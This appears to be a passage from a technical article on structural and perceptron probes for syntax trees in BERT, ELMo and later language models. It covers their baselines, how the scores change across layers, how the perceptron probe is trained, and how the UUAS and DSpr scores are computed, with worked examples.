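The chain baseline uses no embeddings and links each word in an English sentence to the next one. This recovers the 48.9% of edges that join neighbouring words.

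UUAS falls to 26.8 on ELMo's layer 0, which gives each word a vector based only on its spelling, not on its context or position. Two occurrences of "the" have the same vector, so their predicted distance is 0 under any B. The minimum spanning tree therefore normally links them, though the gold tree almost never does.

The decay baseline adds context by a fixed rule, representing each word as an average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve for every step away from the word. Neighbouring words therefore have similar vectors. The probe scores 51.7 on these vectors, barely better than the chain.

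The last baseline feeds the layer-0 vectors into a recurrent network with random, untrained weights, which processes the sentence in both directions. The network is the same size as ELMo's first trained layer and can mix information from the whole sentence. It scores 59.8, the best of the four baselines. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found mostly simple departures from the chain.

The table gives all the results on the Penn Treebank test set. The last two columns show how often the depth probe predicts the smallest depth for the root word, and the rank correlation between its predicted depths and the true depths.

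| Input | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decay average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
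| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

ELMo's layer 1 scores 17.2 points of UUAS higher than the untrained recurrent layer. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, because the main difference between the two is whether that layer was trained. BERT-base beats the same baseline by 20.0 points and BERT-large by 22.7, but those gaps are harder to interpret because BERT also differs from the baseline in its architecture, word pieces and training data, and the comparison does not include an untrained BERT. Still, Hewitt and Manning developed their hypothesis while studying recurrent models such as ELMo and then applied it to BERT without changes, so they did not tailor the probe to BERT.

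The baselines also show how much of each score the probe can achieve without any learned syntax. A UUAS of 60 would be almost no evidence of syntax in BERT, while 80 is well above what word identity and random mixing provide. Depth is easier to guess from the words alone. ELMo's layer 0 vectors contain no information about the rest of the sentence, but the probe can still use them to find the root more than half the time.

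Hewitt and Manning take the results as evidence that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the geometry of these models. This is too strong if it means that the probe usually recovers a whole tree correctly. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* reports 47,332 edges between words in the test set, or about 20 per sentence. With a UUAS of 82.5, the probe misses three or four of these in an average sentence. If the errors were independent, it would get all 20 right only about 2% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the true share is likely higher, but most trees of this length must still contain mistakes.

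The exact form of the syntax distance hypothesis is therefore false for BERT, at least with these treebank trees. The results support an approximate version, in which one linear map makes distances follow the tree much more closely than any baseline does. The correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 matter most because they cover all the distances in a sentence, not only those along edges. Hewitt and Manning did not say in advance what score would confirm the hypothesis, so the support for it comes from how far the models outscore the baselines.

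### How the scores change from layer to layer

In BERT, the scores peak a little past the middle of the network. The best layer is 7 of 12 in BERT-base. In BERT-large, it is 15 of 24 by UUAS and 16 by DSpr. Later researchers often assumed these layers were best. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021), for example, tracked the effects of further training on BERT-base by probing only layer 7.

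The rise in UUAS through the lower layers depends on context from the rest of the sentence. When Pal and Pawar passed each word through BERT by itself, so that self-attention could not use the other words, UUAS fell with depth.

Scores fall again towards the top of the network, and the choice of layer can change which model looks better. BERT-large beats BERT-base when each is probed at its best layer, but at the last layer, on an English web treebank, Pal and Pawar's linear probe scored more than six points lower on BERT-large than on BERT-base. They mention a common explanation for the decline, that the final layers specialise in the task BERT was trained on. Those layers may still encode the syntax tree in a form that a linear map cannot extract.

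*Derivational Probing* found no such decline, but its method largely rules one out. It probes a weighted average of layers 0 to ℓ, rather than layer ℓ alone, and learns the weights along with B. If a new layer doesn't help, training can give it a weight close to zero and keep the previous result. The curves for BERT-base and BERT-large rise and then level off around the middle layers. This fits the earlier findings, since the upper layers add little that a linear probe can use.

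The same method can show at which layers different parts of a tree become recoverable. It averages the layer numbers, weighting each by its share of the total gain in UUAS. If UUAS rose by 10, 20 and 10 points at layers 1, 2 and 3, this "expected layer" would be 2. The experiment used single-clause Wikipedia sentences, with gold trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, the edges inside phrases such as the subject and object had lower expected layers than the edges between the main verb and its dependents. In the running example, The–dog would tend to become recoverable before dog–chased. In GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word from the preceding ones, the two kinds of edge became recoverable at about the same depth.

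In 2026, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* repeated the 2019 procedure with more closely spaced measurements. A BERT layer first applies self-attention and then a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. For three of the models in the table below, the study also trained probes on the vectors between these two steps. DeBERTa and ModernBERT are successors to BERT, and GPT-J is a next-word predictor with 6 billion parameters.

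| Model | Layers | Best UUAS | Position of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 81.5 | Inside layer 8, after self-attention |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 12 | 78.8 | After layer 9 |
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | 78.3 | After layer 8 |
| GPT-2-base | 12 | 77.6 | Inside layer 8, after self-attention |
| ModernBERT-base | 22 | 76.2 | Inside layer 15, after self-attention |

The probe scores highest on BERT-base half a layer beyond the 2019 peak. All three models with measurements inside their layers peak directly after self-attention, at points the original experiment did not examine. However, the study trained only one probe at each point, so small differences between neighbouring points may be noise. Its score of 81.5 for BERT-base also can't be compared directly with the 2019 score of 79.8, because it comes from the development set instead of the test set, and the study gave the models ordinary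 text without the treebank's special symbols and spacing.

In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were next-word predictors such as GPT-2 and Llama, seven were BERT-style models (though not BERT itself), and four were versions of T5, which reads a text with one network and writes its output with another. UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, as in BERT, but for most of the models whose curves they plotted, the best layer was in the first half of the network. GPT-J's peak after 8 of 28 layers fits this pattern, but BERT, DeBERTa, ModernBERT and GPT-2 all peak past the halfway point in the 2026 measurements.

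The 3-billion-parameter T5 had a very different curve from the other 31 models. Most of its layers scored poorly, but layer 13 exceeded 70. A researcher who had probed only a few of its layers could easily have concluded that it encoded little syntax.

These curves extend the 2019 ones only approximately, because Agarwal and colleagues changed the method. They subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its later embeddings to reduce the influence of word meaning. They also used probes with k = 256, a learning rate of 0.0001, up to 300 epochs of training, and gold trees from an automatic parser. Their curves for the smallest and largest GPT-2 models closely match earlier published ones, which suggests that these changes did not produce the curves' overall shape.

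## How the perceptron probe is trained

Like the structural probe, the perceptron probe learns a matrix B. Its training compares the predicted length of the gold tree with the predicted length of the shortest tree that joins the same words, and never compares a predicted distance with a syntactic distance.

### From tagging to parsing to probing

The training method comes from the structured perceptron, which *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (Collins, 2002) applied to labelling words with their parts of speech. The model scores a sequence of labels by adding up the weights of the features in it, such as "saw" labelled as a verb. For each training sentence, the algorithm finds the sequence with the highest score under the current weights. It changes the weights only if that sequence is wrong, raising those of features found only in the correct sequence and lowering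 those of features found only in the wrong one. For example, if the model labels "saw" as a noun in "the man saw the dog", the algorithm raises the weight for "saw" as a verb and lowers the weight for "saw" as a noun. The weight for "dog" as a noun doesn't change, because both sequences contain it.

Collins proved that if some setting of the weights gets every training sentence right by a margin, the algorithm makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds such a setting. The limit does not depend on the number of candidate answers per sentence, which matters for parsing because a 20-word sentence has 20^18 (about 2.6 × 10^23) possible undirected trees.

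The 2005 paper *Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms*, by McDonald, Pereira and colleagues, turned parsing into a search for a spanning tree. Their parser scores every possible edge from a head to a dependent, again with a weighted sum of features, and returns the tree with the highest total. The search allows edges that cross when drawn above the sentence, which occur in 23% of the sentences in their Czech treebank. Prim's algorithm, which the probes use, allows crossing edges too.

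Hall Maudslay and colleagues credit that paper with the structured perceptron parser, but it used a related training algorithm called MIRA, which also requires the correct tree to outscore the others by a margin. A companion paper, *Online Large-Margin Training of Dependency Parsers* (McDonald, Crammer and Pereira, 2005), compares MIRA with a perceptron parser. The margin helped only a little in these parsers. The perceptron parser found the right head for 90.6% of English words and 82.9% of Czech words, compared with 90.9% and 83.3% with MIRA.

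Hall Maudslay and colleagues combined the perceptron loss with the structural probe's distance function in 2020, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell named the result the perceptron probe in 2021. Since the probe predicts distances instead of scores, it selects the tree whose edges have the smallest total distance. The edges have no direction, so Prim's algorithm is enough to find that tree.

The probe is still mathematically close to the 2005 parsers. The squared distance xᵀAx, where x is the difference between two embeddings and A = BᵀB, is a weighted sum of products of the coordinates of x. These products replace the parsers' features, and the entries of A replace their weights. The English parser had 6,998,447 features that its designers defined by hand from words and parts of speech. With 768-dimensional embeddings, A has 295,296 independent entries.

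### One training step

As with the structural probe, the language model's parameters stay fixed. Training repeats these steps:

1. Compute the predicted distance between every two words with the current B.
2. Run Prim's algorithm on these distances to find the predicted tree.
3. Add up the predicted distances along the edges of the gold tree, and do the same for the predicted tree.
4. Subtract the predicted tree's total from the gold tree's total. The difference is the loss for the sentence.
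5. After a batch of sentences, add up their losses and adjust B to reduce the sum.

For a sentence with gold tree t, the loss is

ℓ(B) = Σ_{(i,j) in t} d_B(w_i, w_j) − min_{t′} Σ_{(i,j) in t′} d_B(w_i, w_j)

where t′ ranges over all the trees that join the words of the sentence. The second step must run again after every update, because a new B can change which tree is shortest.

The loss is never negative, because the gold tree is one of the candidates t′, so the smallest total can't exceed the gold tree's total. If the predicted tree is the gold tree, the two totals are equal and the loss is zero. Hall Maudslay and colleagues add that the loss is positive in every other case, which is true except when a wrong tree ties with the gold tree for the smallest total. The loss is then zero, but Prim's algorithm may return the wrong tree.

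Unlike the structural probe's objective, the perceptron probe's does not divide each sentence's loss by the square of its length. The imbalance between long and short sentences is smaller because each total for an n-word sentence sums over n − 1 edges instead of all pairs of words. A 50-word sentence has only about 12 times as many edges as a 5-word sentence. A sentence whose predicted tree is already correct adds nothing to the loss, whatever its length.

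### The gradient

For one pair of words, the squared distance ‖Bx‖² has the gradient 2Bxxᵀ with respect to B. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore

2B ( Σ_gold xxᵀ − Σ_predicted xxᵀ )

where the first sum runs over the edges of the gold tree and the second over those of the predicted tree. An edge that belongs to both trees adds the same matrix to both sums, so it cancels. What remains are the gold edges that the probe missed and the wrong edges that it chose instead. Both trees have n − 1 edges, so there are equally many of each.

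The predicted tree also depends on B, but a small enough change in B doesn't change the tree unless two trees are tied. At a tie, training can use the gradient for whichever tree Prim's algorithm returns.

Prediction 1, the set of distances used above to illustrate the structural probe, gives these totals for "The dog chased a cat":

| Edge | Distance | Gold tree | Predicted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
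| The–dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| dog–chased | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| cat–a | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| chased–cat | 1.4 | 1.4 | |
| chased–a | 1.3 | | 1.3 |
| **Total** | | **4.4** | **4.3** |

The loss is 0.1. Three edges cancel, and the gradient directly pushes only the other two distances: chased–cat down and chased–a up.

Because the other eight distances are already exact, the structural probe's gradient for this sentence equals the perceptron probe's divided by 25. The two kinds of training begin to differ only when the distances cross.

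Hall Maudslay and colleagues define the distance with a square root and say they square it in the structural probe's loss, but they do not say whether they also square it in the perceptron loss. For a given B, the predicted tree is the same either way, and shared edges still cancel. Without squaring, however, the loss for Prediction 1 would be √1.4 − √1.3, or about 0.043, and the gradient for each edge would be Bxxᵀ/‖Bx‖. Long edges would then affect the update less, relative to short ones, than they do with squared distances.

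### Where training stops

If the other distances in Prediction 1 stay the same, the perceptron loss reaches zero once the distance between "chased" and "cat" is less than or equal to the distance between "chased" and "a". The structural probe's training continues past that point.

The loss is zero exactly when every two unlinked words are at least as far apart as each edge on the path between them in the gold tree. If an unlinked pair were closer than one of those edges, replacing that edge with a link between the pair would give a shorter tree. In the running example, the paths between the six unlinked pairs have 16 edges in all, so the condition consists of 16 inequalities. Prediction 1 violates only one, because chased–a is shorter than chased–cat. The structural probe, by contrast, has zero loss only if it matches all ten distances exactly.

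Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that the perceptron probe could minimise its loss just by encoding each pair of words as "near" or "far". The inequalities allow even more freedom. Two linked words in different clauses can be farther apart than two unlinked words in the same clause, as long as every other pair with one word in each of the two clauses is at least as far apart as the linked pair.

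The two losses can therefore rank the same predictions very differently. This table applies both to several sets of distances for the running example, leaving out the structural probe's division by 25:

| Predicted distances | Structural error | Perceptron loss | Shortest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | One edge wrong |
| Prediction 1, halved | 10.15 | 0.05 | One edge wrong |
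| Twice the syntactic distances | 20 | 0 | Correct |
| 1 for linked pairs, 1.1 for all others | 9.4 | 0 | Correct |
| 0 for every pair | 20 | 0 | All trees tied |

In the fourth row, the distances identify every edge but do not show how far apart other pairs of words are in the tree. The second and fifth rows suggest a weakness in the perceptron loss.

### Why a zero matrix also minimises the loss

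Multiplying B by a nonzero number c multiplies every squared distance, and therefore the perceptron loss, by c², but doesn't change the predicted tree. So when the probe gets a sentence wrong, shrinking B always reduces the loss without making any more edges correct, as in the second row of the table. If B = 0, every two words are at distance 0, so all trees tie and the loss is zero, but the probe predicts nothing.

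A slightly scaled-down copy of any matrix with a positive loss has a lower loss, so no such matrix is a local minimum, whatever its rank. If some non-zero B makes the gold tree the shortest for every training sentence, that B has the same minimum loss as the zero matrix. If none does, which is likely with thousands of sentences, the zero matrix is the only minimum, so training has to stop before reaching it to produce a useful probe.

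Like the structural probe's loss, the perceptron loss with squared distances is convex in A when the rank is unrestricted. The gold tree's total is linear in A, and the smallest total over all trees is concave because it is the minimum of linear functions. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives a convex function. Convexity is useful for the structural probe but guarantees very little here, because A = 0 is always an optimal solution.

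Small steps of plain gradient descent also tend to shrink the matrix B. As the step size approaches zero, the sum of B's squared entries falls at a rate of four times the loss. Larger steps and Adam's separate step sizes for each entry can offset this shrinkage, so the result does not directly apply to actual training runs.

Collins can start his algorithm with all weights at zero because each mistake still adds the difference between the correct and predicted features to the weights. The probe has to start from a non-zero matrix because its gradient has B as a factor, so at B = 0 the gradient is zero and training would never change B. The limit on mistakes doesn't carry over to the probe either, because its proof relies on updates to the weights themselves, and the probe updates B, which changes the weights in A only indirectly.

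LeCun (2006) explains in tutorial slides that the perceptron loss has no margin, so nothing in it prevents a model from giving almost the same score to every answer. He adds that the loss works "pretty well in practice", particularly with models that can't produce such flat scores. The perceptron probe can produce them, but its published results show that it did not collapse. It had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, which a matrix near zero could achieve only if it still ranked the distances well.

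A margin would rule out the zero solution, B = 0. MIRA requires the correct tree to beat each wrong tree by at least the number of words with the wrong head. A margin for the probe would similarly require each wrong tree to be longer than the gold tree by at least 1 for every wrong edge. With B = 0, all trees have length 0, so the loss would be positive. The true syntactic distances would meet the requirement, since replacing an edge of length 1 with an unlinked pair adds at least 1 to the total. In Prediction 1, chased–a would have to be at least 1 longer than chased–cat, and their distances in the gold tree are 2 and 1. Any larger multiple of the syntactic distances would also work, so the perceptron probe would still not be trained to match exact distances, as a structural probe is.

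The lack of a fixed scale also limits how researchers can use the distances. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* trains structural probes and then uses regression to test how the predicted distance between chosen words changes with the construction they appear in. The result for each layer is roughly in tree steps, because the probes were trained to predict the number of tree steps between words. A perceptron probe's distances would have arbitrary units that could differ from layer to layer.

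### Published settings and the choice of hyperparameters

Both papers that trained perceptron probes used dropout, which sets a random share of values to zero during training to reduce overfitting. They chose the dropout rate, the learning rate and the rank of B by random search, which tries random combinations and keeps the best.

| | 2020 experiments | 2021 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Last layer of multilingual BERT | Every fourth layer of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (large versions) |
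| Training sentences | Up to 9,600 per language | 9,444, all English |
| Batch size | 64 sentences | 64 sentences |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |
| Rank | Up to 768 | 1 to the full embedding dimension |
| Learning rate | Range not stated | 0.00005 to 0.005 |
| Dropout rate | Range not stated | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Random trials | Number not stated | 10 |
| Early stopping | After 5 steps, based on loss reduction | After 15 steps without a lower loss |
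| Maximum length | Not stated | 20 epochs |

The 2021 probes were trained on 9,444 sentences in batches of 64, or about 148 updates per epoch. They received at most about 3,000 updates in total, far fewer than Hewitt and Manning allowed.

In the 2020 experiments, Hall Maudslay and colleagues chose hyperparameters by loss on the development set. This is reasonable for the structural probe, because its loss compares predictions with fixed targets. Agarwal and colleagues likewise stopped training their structural probes when the loss on held-out sentences had not improved for 50 epochs. For the perceptron probe, however, a lower loss may only mean that B is smaller. Halving Prediction 1 halves the loss but yields the same tree. A matrix that makes more mistakes can even have a lower loss if it is small enough.

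Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also used development loss to choose which layer of each language model to report, but this loss depends on the size of the embeddings as well as that of B. If one layer's vectors were all half as long as another's but otherwise identical, the same B would give a quarter of the loss and the same trees. Neither paper describes a correction for scale or a safeguard against collapse.

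Choosing by UUAS on the development set would avoid the problem, because UUAS depends only on the trees. Rescaling each matrix to a fixed size before comparing losses would help with differences in B, but not with differences between layers. The flaw is unlikely to explain the perceptron probe's good UUAS scores, because shrinking B does not improve UUAS on the test sentences. A poor choice of hyperparameters would tend to make the probe score lower than it could. The choice of layers in the 2021 experiments is less reliable, because the layer with the lowest loss may not produce the most accurate trees.

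### Does the training build in the trees?

The perceptron loss compares the gold tree only with other trees, never with a table of distances that might not form a tree. A reviewer of the 2020 paper objected that this constraint makes it impossible to tell whether the probe discovered trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues accepted the concern as valid but saw no reason to exempt the structural probe, which trains on the same trees converted into distances.

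The reply is correct about the training data. A tree and its table of distances determine each other, so both probes receive the same information about each sentence. Both also use Prim's algorithm on new sentences, which would return trees even for a random B, so getting trees as output is not evidence about the embeddings. That evidence has to come from how many gold edges the trees contain on held-out sentences, compared with suitable baselines.

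The objection is stronger when the claim is about distances across the whole sentence. The structural probe's distance function does not force its predictions to resemble a tree. If its predictions on new sentences still come close to tree distances, the embeddings must contain information about the distances between unlinked words as well as about the edges. A perceptron probe can get every edge right with nearly equal distances, such as 1 between linked words and 1.1 between all other pairs. Its success supports the narrower claim that a linear map of the embeddings can identify which words share an edge. Testing Hewitt and Manning's stronger hypothesis requires looking at the distances themselves.

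## Edge accuracy and distance correlation as scores

A probe can identify every edge in a sentence and still get most of the distances wrong, so researchers score edges and distances separately. UUAS compares the probe's minimum spanning tree with the gold tree. DSpr measures how well the order of the predicted distances matches the order of the syntactic distances, including those between words that share no edge. Researchers compute these scores in different ways, which can change a result by several points.

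### How researchers compute UUAS

UUAS, the undirected unlabeled attachment score, is the share of gold edges that the predicted trees contain. If E_s is the set of gold edges in sentence s and Ê_s is the set of predicted edges, then

UUAS = Σ_s |E_s ∩ Ê_s| / Σ_s |E_s|

The gold and predicted trees for a sentence have the same number of edges, so the share of gold edges found equals the share of predicted edges that are correct.

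This formula, from *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, pools the edges of all the test sentences instead of computing a percentage for each sentence and averaging them. Suppose a probe finds all 4 edges of a 5-word sentence and 14 of the 20 edges of a 21-word sentence. Pooling gives 18/24, or 75%, while averaging 100% and 70% gives 85%.

Averaging scores over sentences gives short sentences more weight than pooling does, and short sentences are easier. A tree drawn at random from all possible trees on n words contains a given gold edge with probability 2/n, so random guessing would score 100% on two words, 40% on five and less than 10% on 21. *Structured Tree Alignment for Evaluation of (Speech) Constituency Parsing* (2024) describes the same effect in constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. Pooled scores in that task are lower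 than averages over sentences.

Whether punctuation is counted also affects UUAS. Hewitt and Manning leave it out, as is standard in parsing. In the English ParTUT treebank, 12% of all tokens are punctuation attached to a head, on average about eight positions away, according to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*. If a probe found 80% of the other edges but only 40% of these, including them would lower its UUAS to about 75%. If another word depends on a punctuation mark, removing the mark can also split the gold tree. The evaluation in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* adds edges to bridge such gaps.

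Parsing research has the same comparability problem. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026), which prompts language models to parse sentences, leaves out punctuation and counts missing answers as errors. It warns that its attachment scores are directly comparable only with scores computed under the same choices.

### How researchers compute DSpr

DSpr, or distance Spearman, is a rank correlation. Spearman's method replaces each value in two lists with its rank within that list, gives tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. A result of 1 means the lists have the same order, and −1 means one reverses the other.

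Hewitt and Manning compute DSpr in three steps:

1. For each word, they correlate its predicted distances to the words in the sentence with the corresponding syntactic distances.
2. They average these correlations over all sentences of the same length.
3. They average the results for lengths 5 to 50.

Hewitt and Manning chose this range to avoid short, simple sentences and lengths that are rare in the test data. Each of the 46 lengths has the same weight, no matter how many sentences have that length. DSpr and pooled UUAS therefore weight the same test sentences differently. Hewitt and Manning state their punctuation rule only for UUAS and for finding the root, not for DSpr.

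Limisiewicz and Mareček use the same range of lengths. Hall Maudslay and colleagues describe DSpr as the Spearman correlation between predicted and gold distances but don't say how they average it. They removed one-word sentences and sentences of more than 50 words from their data.

DSpr, like the minimum spanning tree, depends only on the order of the predicted distances, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged.

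In practice, even a probe that orders the word pairs perfectly gets a correlation slightly below 1, because syntactic distances are whole numbers with many ties, while a probe's predictions almost never tie exactly. In "The dog chased a cat", predictions with no ties can reach a correlation of at most about 0.95 over the ten word pairs, even if they never place a nearer pair after a farther one.

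### Two sets of predictions, scored both ways

Prediction 1, the set of distances used above to illustrate both kinds of training, gets eight distances exactly right but puts "chased" closer to "a" than to "cat". Prediction 2 does the opposite. It puts every linked pair at distance 1 and every other pair farther apart, but it gets the order of those other pairs backwards. The table shows the distances, with their ranks in brackets:

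| Pair | Gold tree | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The–dog | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2) | 1 (2.5) |
| dog–chased | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2) | 1 (2.5) |
| cat–a | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2) | 1 (2.5) |
| chased–cat | 1 (2.5) | 1.4 (5) | 1 (2.5) |
| chased–a | 2 (6) | 1.3 (4) | 1.9 (9) |
| The–chased | 2 (6) | 2 (6.5) | 1.9 (9) |
| dog–cat | 2 (6) | 2 (6.5) | 1.9 (9) |
| dog–a | 3 (8.5) | 3 (8.5) | 1.7 (6.5) |
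| The–cat | 3 (8.5) | 3 (8.5) | 1.7 (6.5) |
| The–a | 4 (10) | 4 (10) | 1.5 (5) |

In Prediction 2, "The" and "a" are the closest of the unlinked pairs, although they are the farthest apart in the gold tree. The minimum spanning tree still matches the gold tree, because all four gold edges have shorter predicted distances than any unlinked pair.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues added a third score, DSpr_P+FW. They run Prim's algorithm on the predicted distances to build a tree, then use Floyd–Warshall to count the steps between words in that tree. These counts replace the original predictions in the correlation. The procedure turns Prediction 2 into the exact gold distances. For Prediction 1, it produces the chain The–dog–chased–a–cat, in which six of the ten distances are wrong.

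| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UUAS | 75% | 100% |
| Correlation over the ten pairs | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Correlation for each word, then averaged | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Correlation over the ten pairs after tree reconstruction | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Perceptron loss | 0.1 | 0 |

Prediction 2 has the better UUAS and the better correlation after tree reconstruction, while Prediction 1 has the better correlation on the original distances.

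The correlations for each word leave out the word's distance to itself. That distance is zero in both tables, so including it would add a value that is always ranked correctly and raise the averages to 0.94 for Prediction 1 and 0.80 for Prediction 2. The effect is smaller in longer sentences, where each word has more distances to rank. Hewitt and Manning's definition does not specify whether to include it.

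Both tables are possible outputs of a probe. To check this, place "chased" at the origin. The dot product of the vectors for any two other words i and j must then be

½ ( d(i, chased) + d(j, chased) − d(i, j) )

Vectors with these dot products exist if the 4-by-4 matrix of the products is positive semi-definite. This holds for both predictions, so five points in four dimensions can have exactly these squared distances. A matrix B of rank 4 can map a sentence's five embeddings to such points if the differences between the embeddings are linearly independent. A real probe has much less freedom because it has to use the same B for every sentence.

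### Why each score suits one probe

Training the structural probe tends to put all the distances in the right order, which raises DSpr. The perceptron probe is trained only to recover the gold tree, so its training objective is closer to UUAS. Prediction 2 already has zero perceptron loss, so the loss would provide no signal to correct the reverse order of its unlinked pairs.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues find it unsurprising that each probe does better on the score closer to its training objective. Neither score matches the corresponding objective exactly, because DSpr doesn't measure the sizes of the distances and UUAS doesn't measure how much longer the gold tree is than the predicted one.

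The two scores are also not independent. If every word's distances are in the right order, the minimum spanning tree must be the gold tree. To see why, take two unlinked words u and v, and let x–y be any edge on the path between them, with x nearer to u. The proof compares three distances:

- From v, the word u is at least as many steps away as x, so d(u, v) is at least d(x, v).
- From x, the word v is at least as many steps away as y, so d(x, v) is at least d(x, y).

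If x is u, or y is v, the two distances being compared are the same. The two words in the unlinked pair are therefore at least as far apart as the ends of every edge on the path between them. If pairs with unequal tree distances also have unequal predicted distances, the unlinked words are strictly farther apart than the ends of any of those edges, and the gold tree is shorter than every other tree.

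The reverse does not hold, as Prediction 2 shows, so a perfect order is a stronger result than a perfect tree. But when the order contains mistakes, a higher DSpr does not guarantee a higher UUAS.

In their later experiments, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe only on DSpr and the perceptron probe only on UUAS. This tests each probe on what it was trained to do. But when the two probes respond differently to the same change in the data, the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the training objective and how much from the score.

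### What UUAS leaves out

UUAS counts every wrong edge equally. In Prediction 1, the wrong edge joins "chased" to "a", two steps apart in the gold tree. Suppose another probe finds the edges The–dog, dog–chased and chased–cat but attaches "a" to "The", four steps away at the opposite end of the gold tree. UUAS is 75% in both cases, but the correlation after tree reconstruction is 0.72 for the first tree and only 0.17 for the second. A probe that relies on word identity could easily make the second mistake, since both words are articles.

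UUAS also doesn't measure how close a decision was. If the chased–cat distance in Prediction 1 fell from 1.4 to just under 1.3, UUAS would rise from 75% to 100%. Pal and Pawar note that UUAS shows only whether the predicted tree contains an edge, not how strongly the probe connects the two words. To visualise a probe's predictions, they divide the predicted distance for each pair of words by the syntactic distance. In Prediction 1, this ratio is 1.4 for chased–cat and 0.65 for chased–a.

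They call this ratio "strength", but a higher value means the probe puts the words farther apart than it should. The ratio also depends on scale, so it suits the structural probe, for which 1 is the correct value, better than the perceptron probe, whose distances have arbitrary units.

### What DSpr leaves out

A probe can have a high DSpr and still produce a very poor tree, because edges are only a small share of the word pairs in a long sentence. Suppose the gold tree for a 21-word sentence is a chain, with each word linked to the next. A probe predicts 2 for linked words, 1.9 for words two steps apart and the exact distance for all other pairs. Squared distances between real vectors can take these values.

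The correlation over all 210 pairs is about 0.99. But the minimum spanning tree first takes all 19 links of length 1.9, since they form no loops. These links connect the odd-numbered words in one chain and the even-numbered words in another. One of the 20 gold edges then joins the two chains. It is the only gold edge in the tree, so UUAS is 5%.

This example is extreme, but the scores also disagree on real embeddings. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes for 11 languages on a 104-language version of BERT. They compared the results with two baselines, a left-to-right chain and the same model with random parameters in its attention layers.

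In four of the languages, the chain had the higher UUAS but the untrained model had the higher DSpr:

| Language | UUAS, chain | UUAS, untrained | DSpr, chain | DSpr, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 0.573 | 0.657 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 0.489 | 0.611 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 0.578 | 0.656 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 0.493 | 0.590 |

In the other seven languages, the untrained model did better on both scores. Neither baseline has learned to combine words into a sentence structure, so a DSpr of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence of learned syntax. Which baseline is stronger also depends on the score, so a study has to compare each score with the stronger baseline for that score.

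Distance functions can also rank differently on the two scores. In the English results of *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, the RBF kernel had the highest UUAS, but the polynomial kernel had the highest DSpr, at 0.76, despite a UUAS of only 59.7. The choice between the two kernels would depend on whether edges or distances mattered more.

### Which claims the scores can support

A UUAS well above suitable baselines supports the claim that a probe can extract many of the edges from the embeddings. The natural measure for a claim about whole trees is the share of sentences in which every edge is correct. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell warn that a single score can hide mistakes on a few hard dependencies when many others are easy, so an average is weak evidence about any particular construction.

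DSpr is better suited to testing whether distances in the embedding space follow distances across the whole tree. Hewitt and Manning cite subject–verb agreement as a reason these distances matter. A verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns stand between them, and the subject is closer to the verb in the tree than those nouns are. DSpr compares these distances directly, whereas placing the subject closer to the verb doesn't raise UUAS unless the predicted tree also contains the right edges.

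Neither edge accuracy nor distance correlation tests the strictest version of the hypothesis, that the squared distance between two words equals the number of tree steps between them. The average absolute error would test this, and it is 0.11 per pair for Prediction 1 and 0.54 for Prediction 2.

The correlation after tree reconstruction evaluates the predicted tree as a whole. Unlike UUAS, it distinguishes a nearly correct attachment from a badly misplaced one. But reconstruction discards everything in the original distances except the tree, so the correlation cannot show that the embedding space itself reflects distances between unlinked words.

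The choice of score can change conclusions about which languages a model represents best. Chi and colleagues compared a group they called Western European (Czech, English, French, German and Spanish) with the other six languages. In their table, the Western European group averages 81.6 UUAS and the others 72.9. The Western European group's lead over the stronger baseline is also larger, at 24.3 points compared with 20.1. The DSpr averages are much closer, at 0.846 and 0.805, and the Western European group's lead over the baseline is slightly smaller, at 0.168 compared with 0.181. The model therefore has a clear advantage in Western European languages on edges, but its advantage on distances disappears when measured against the baselines.

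## The two probes compared on nine languages

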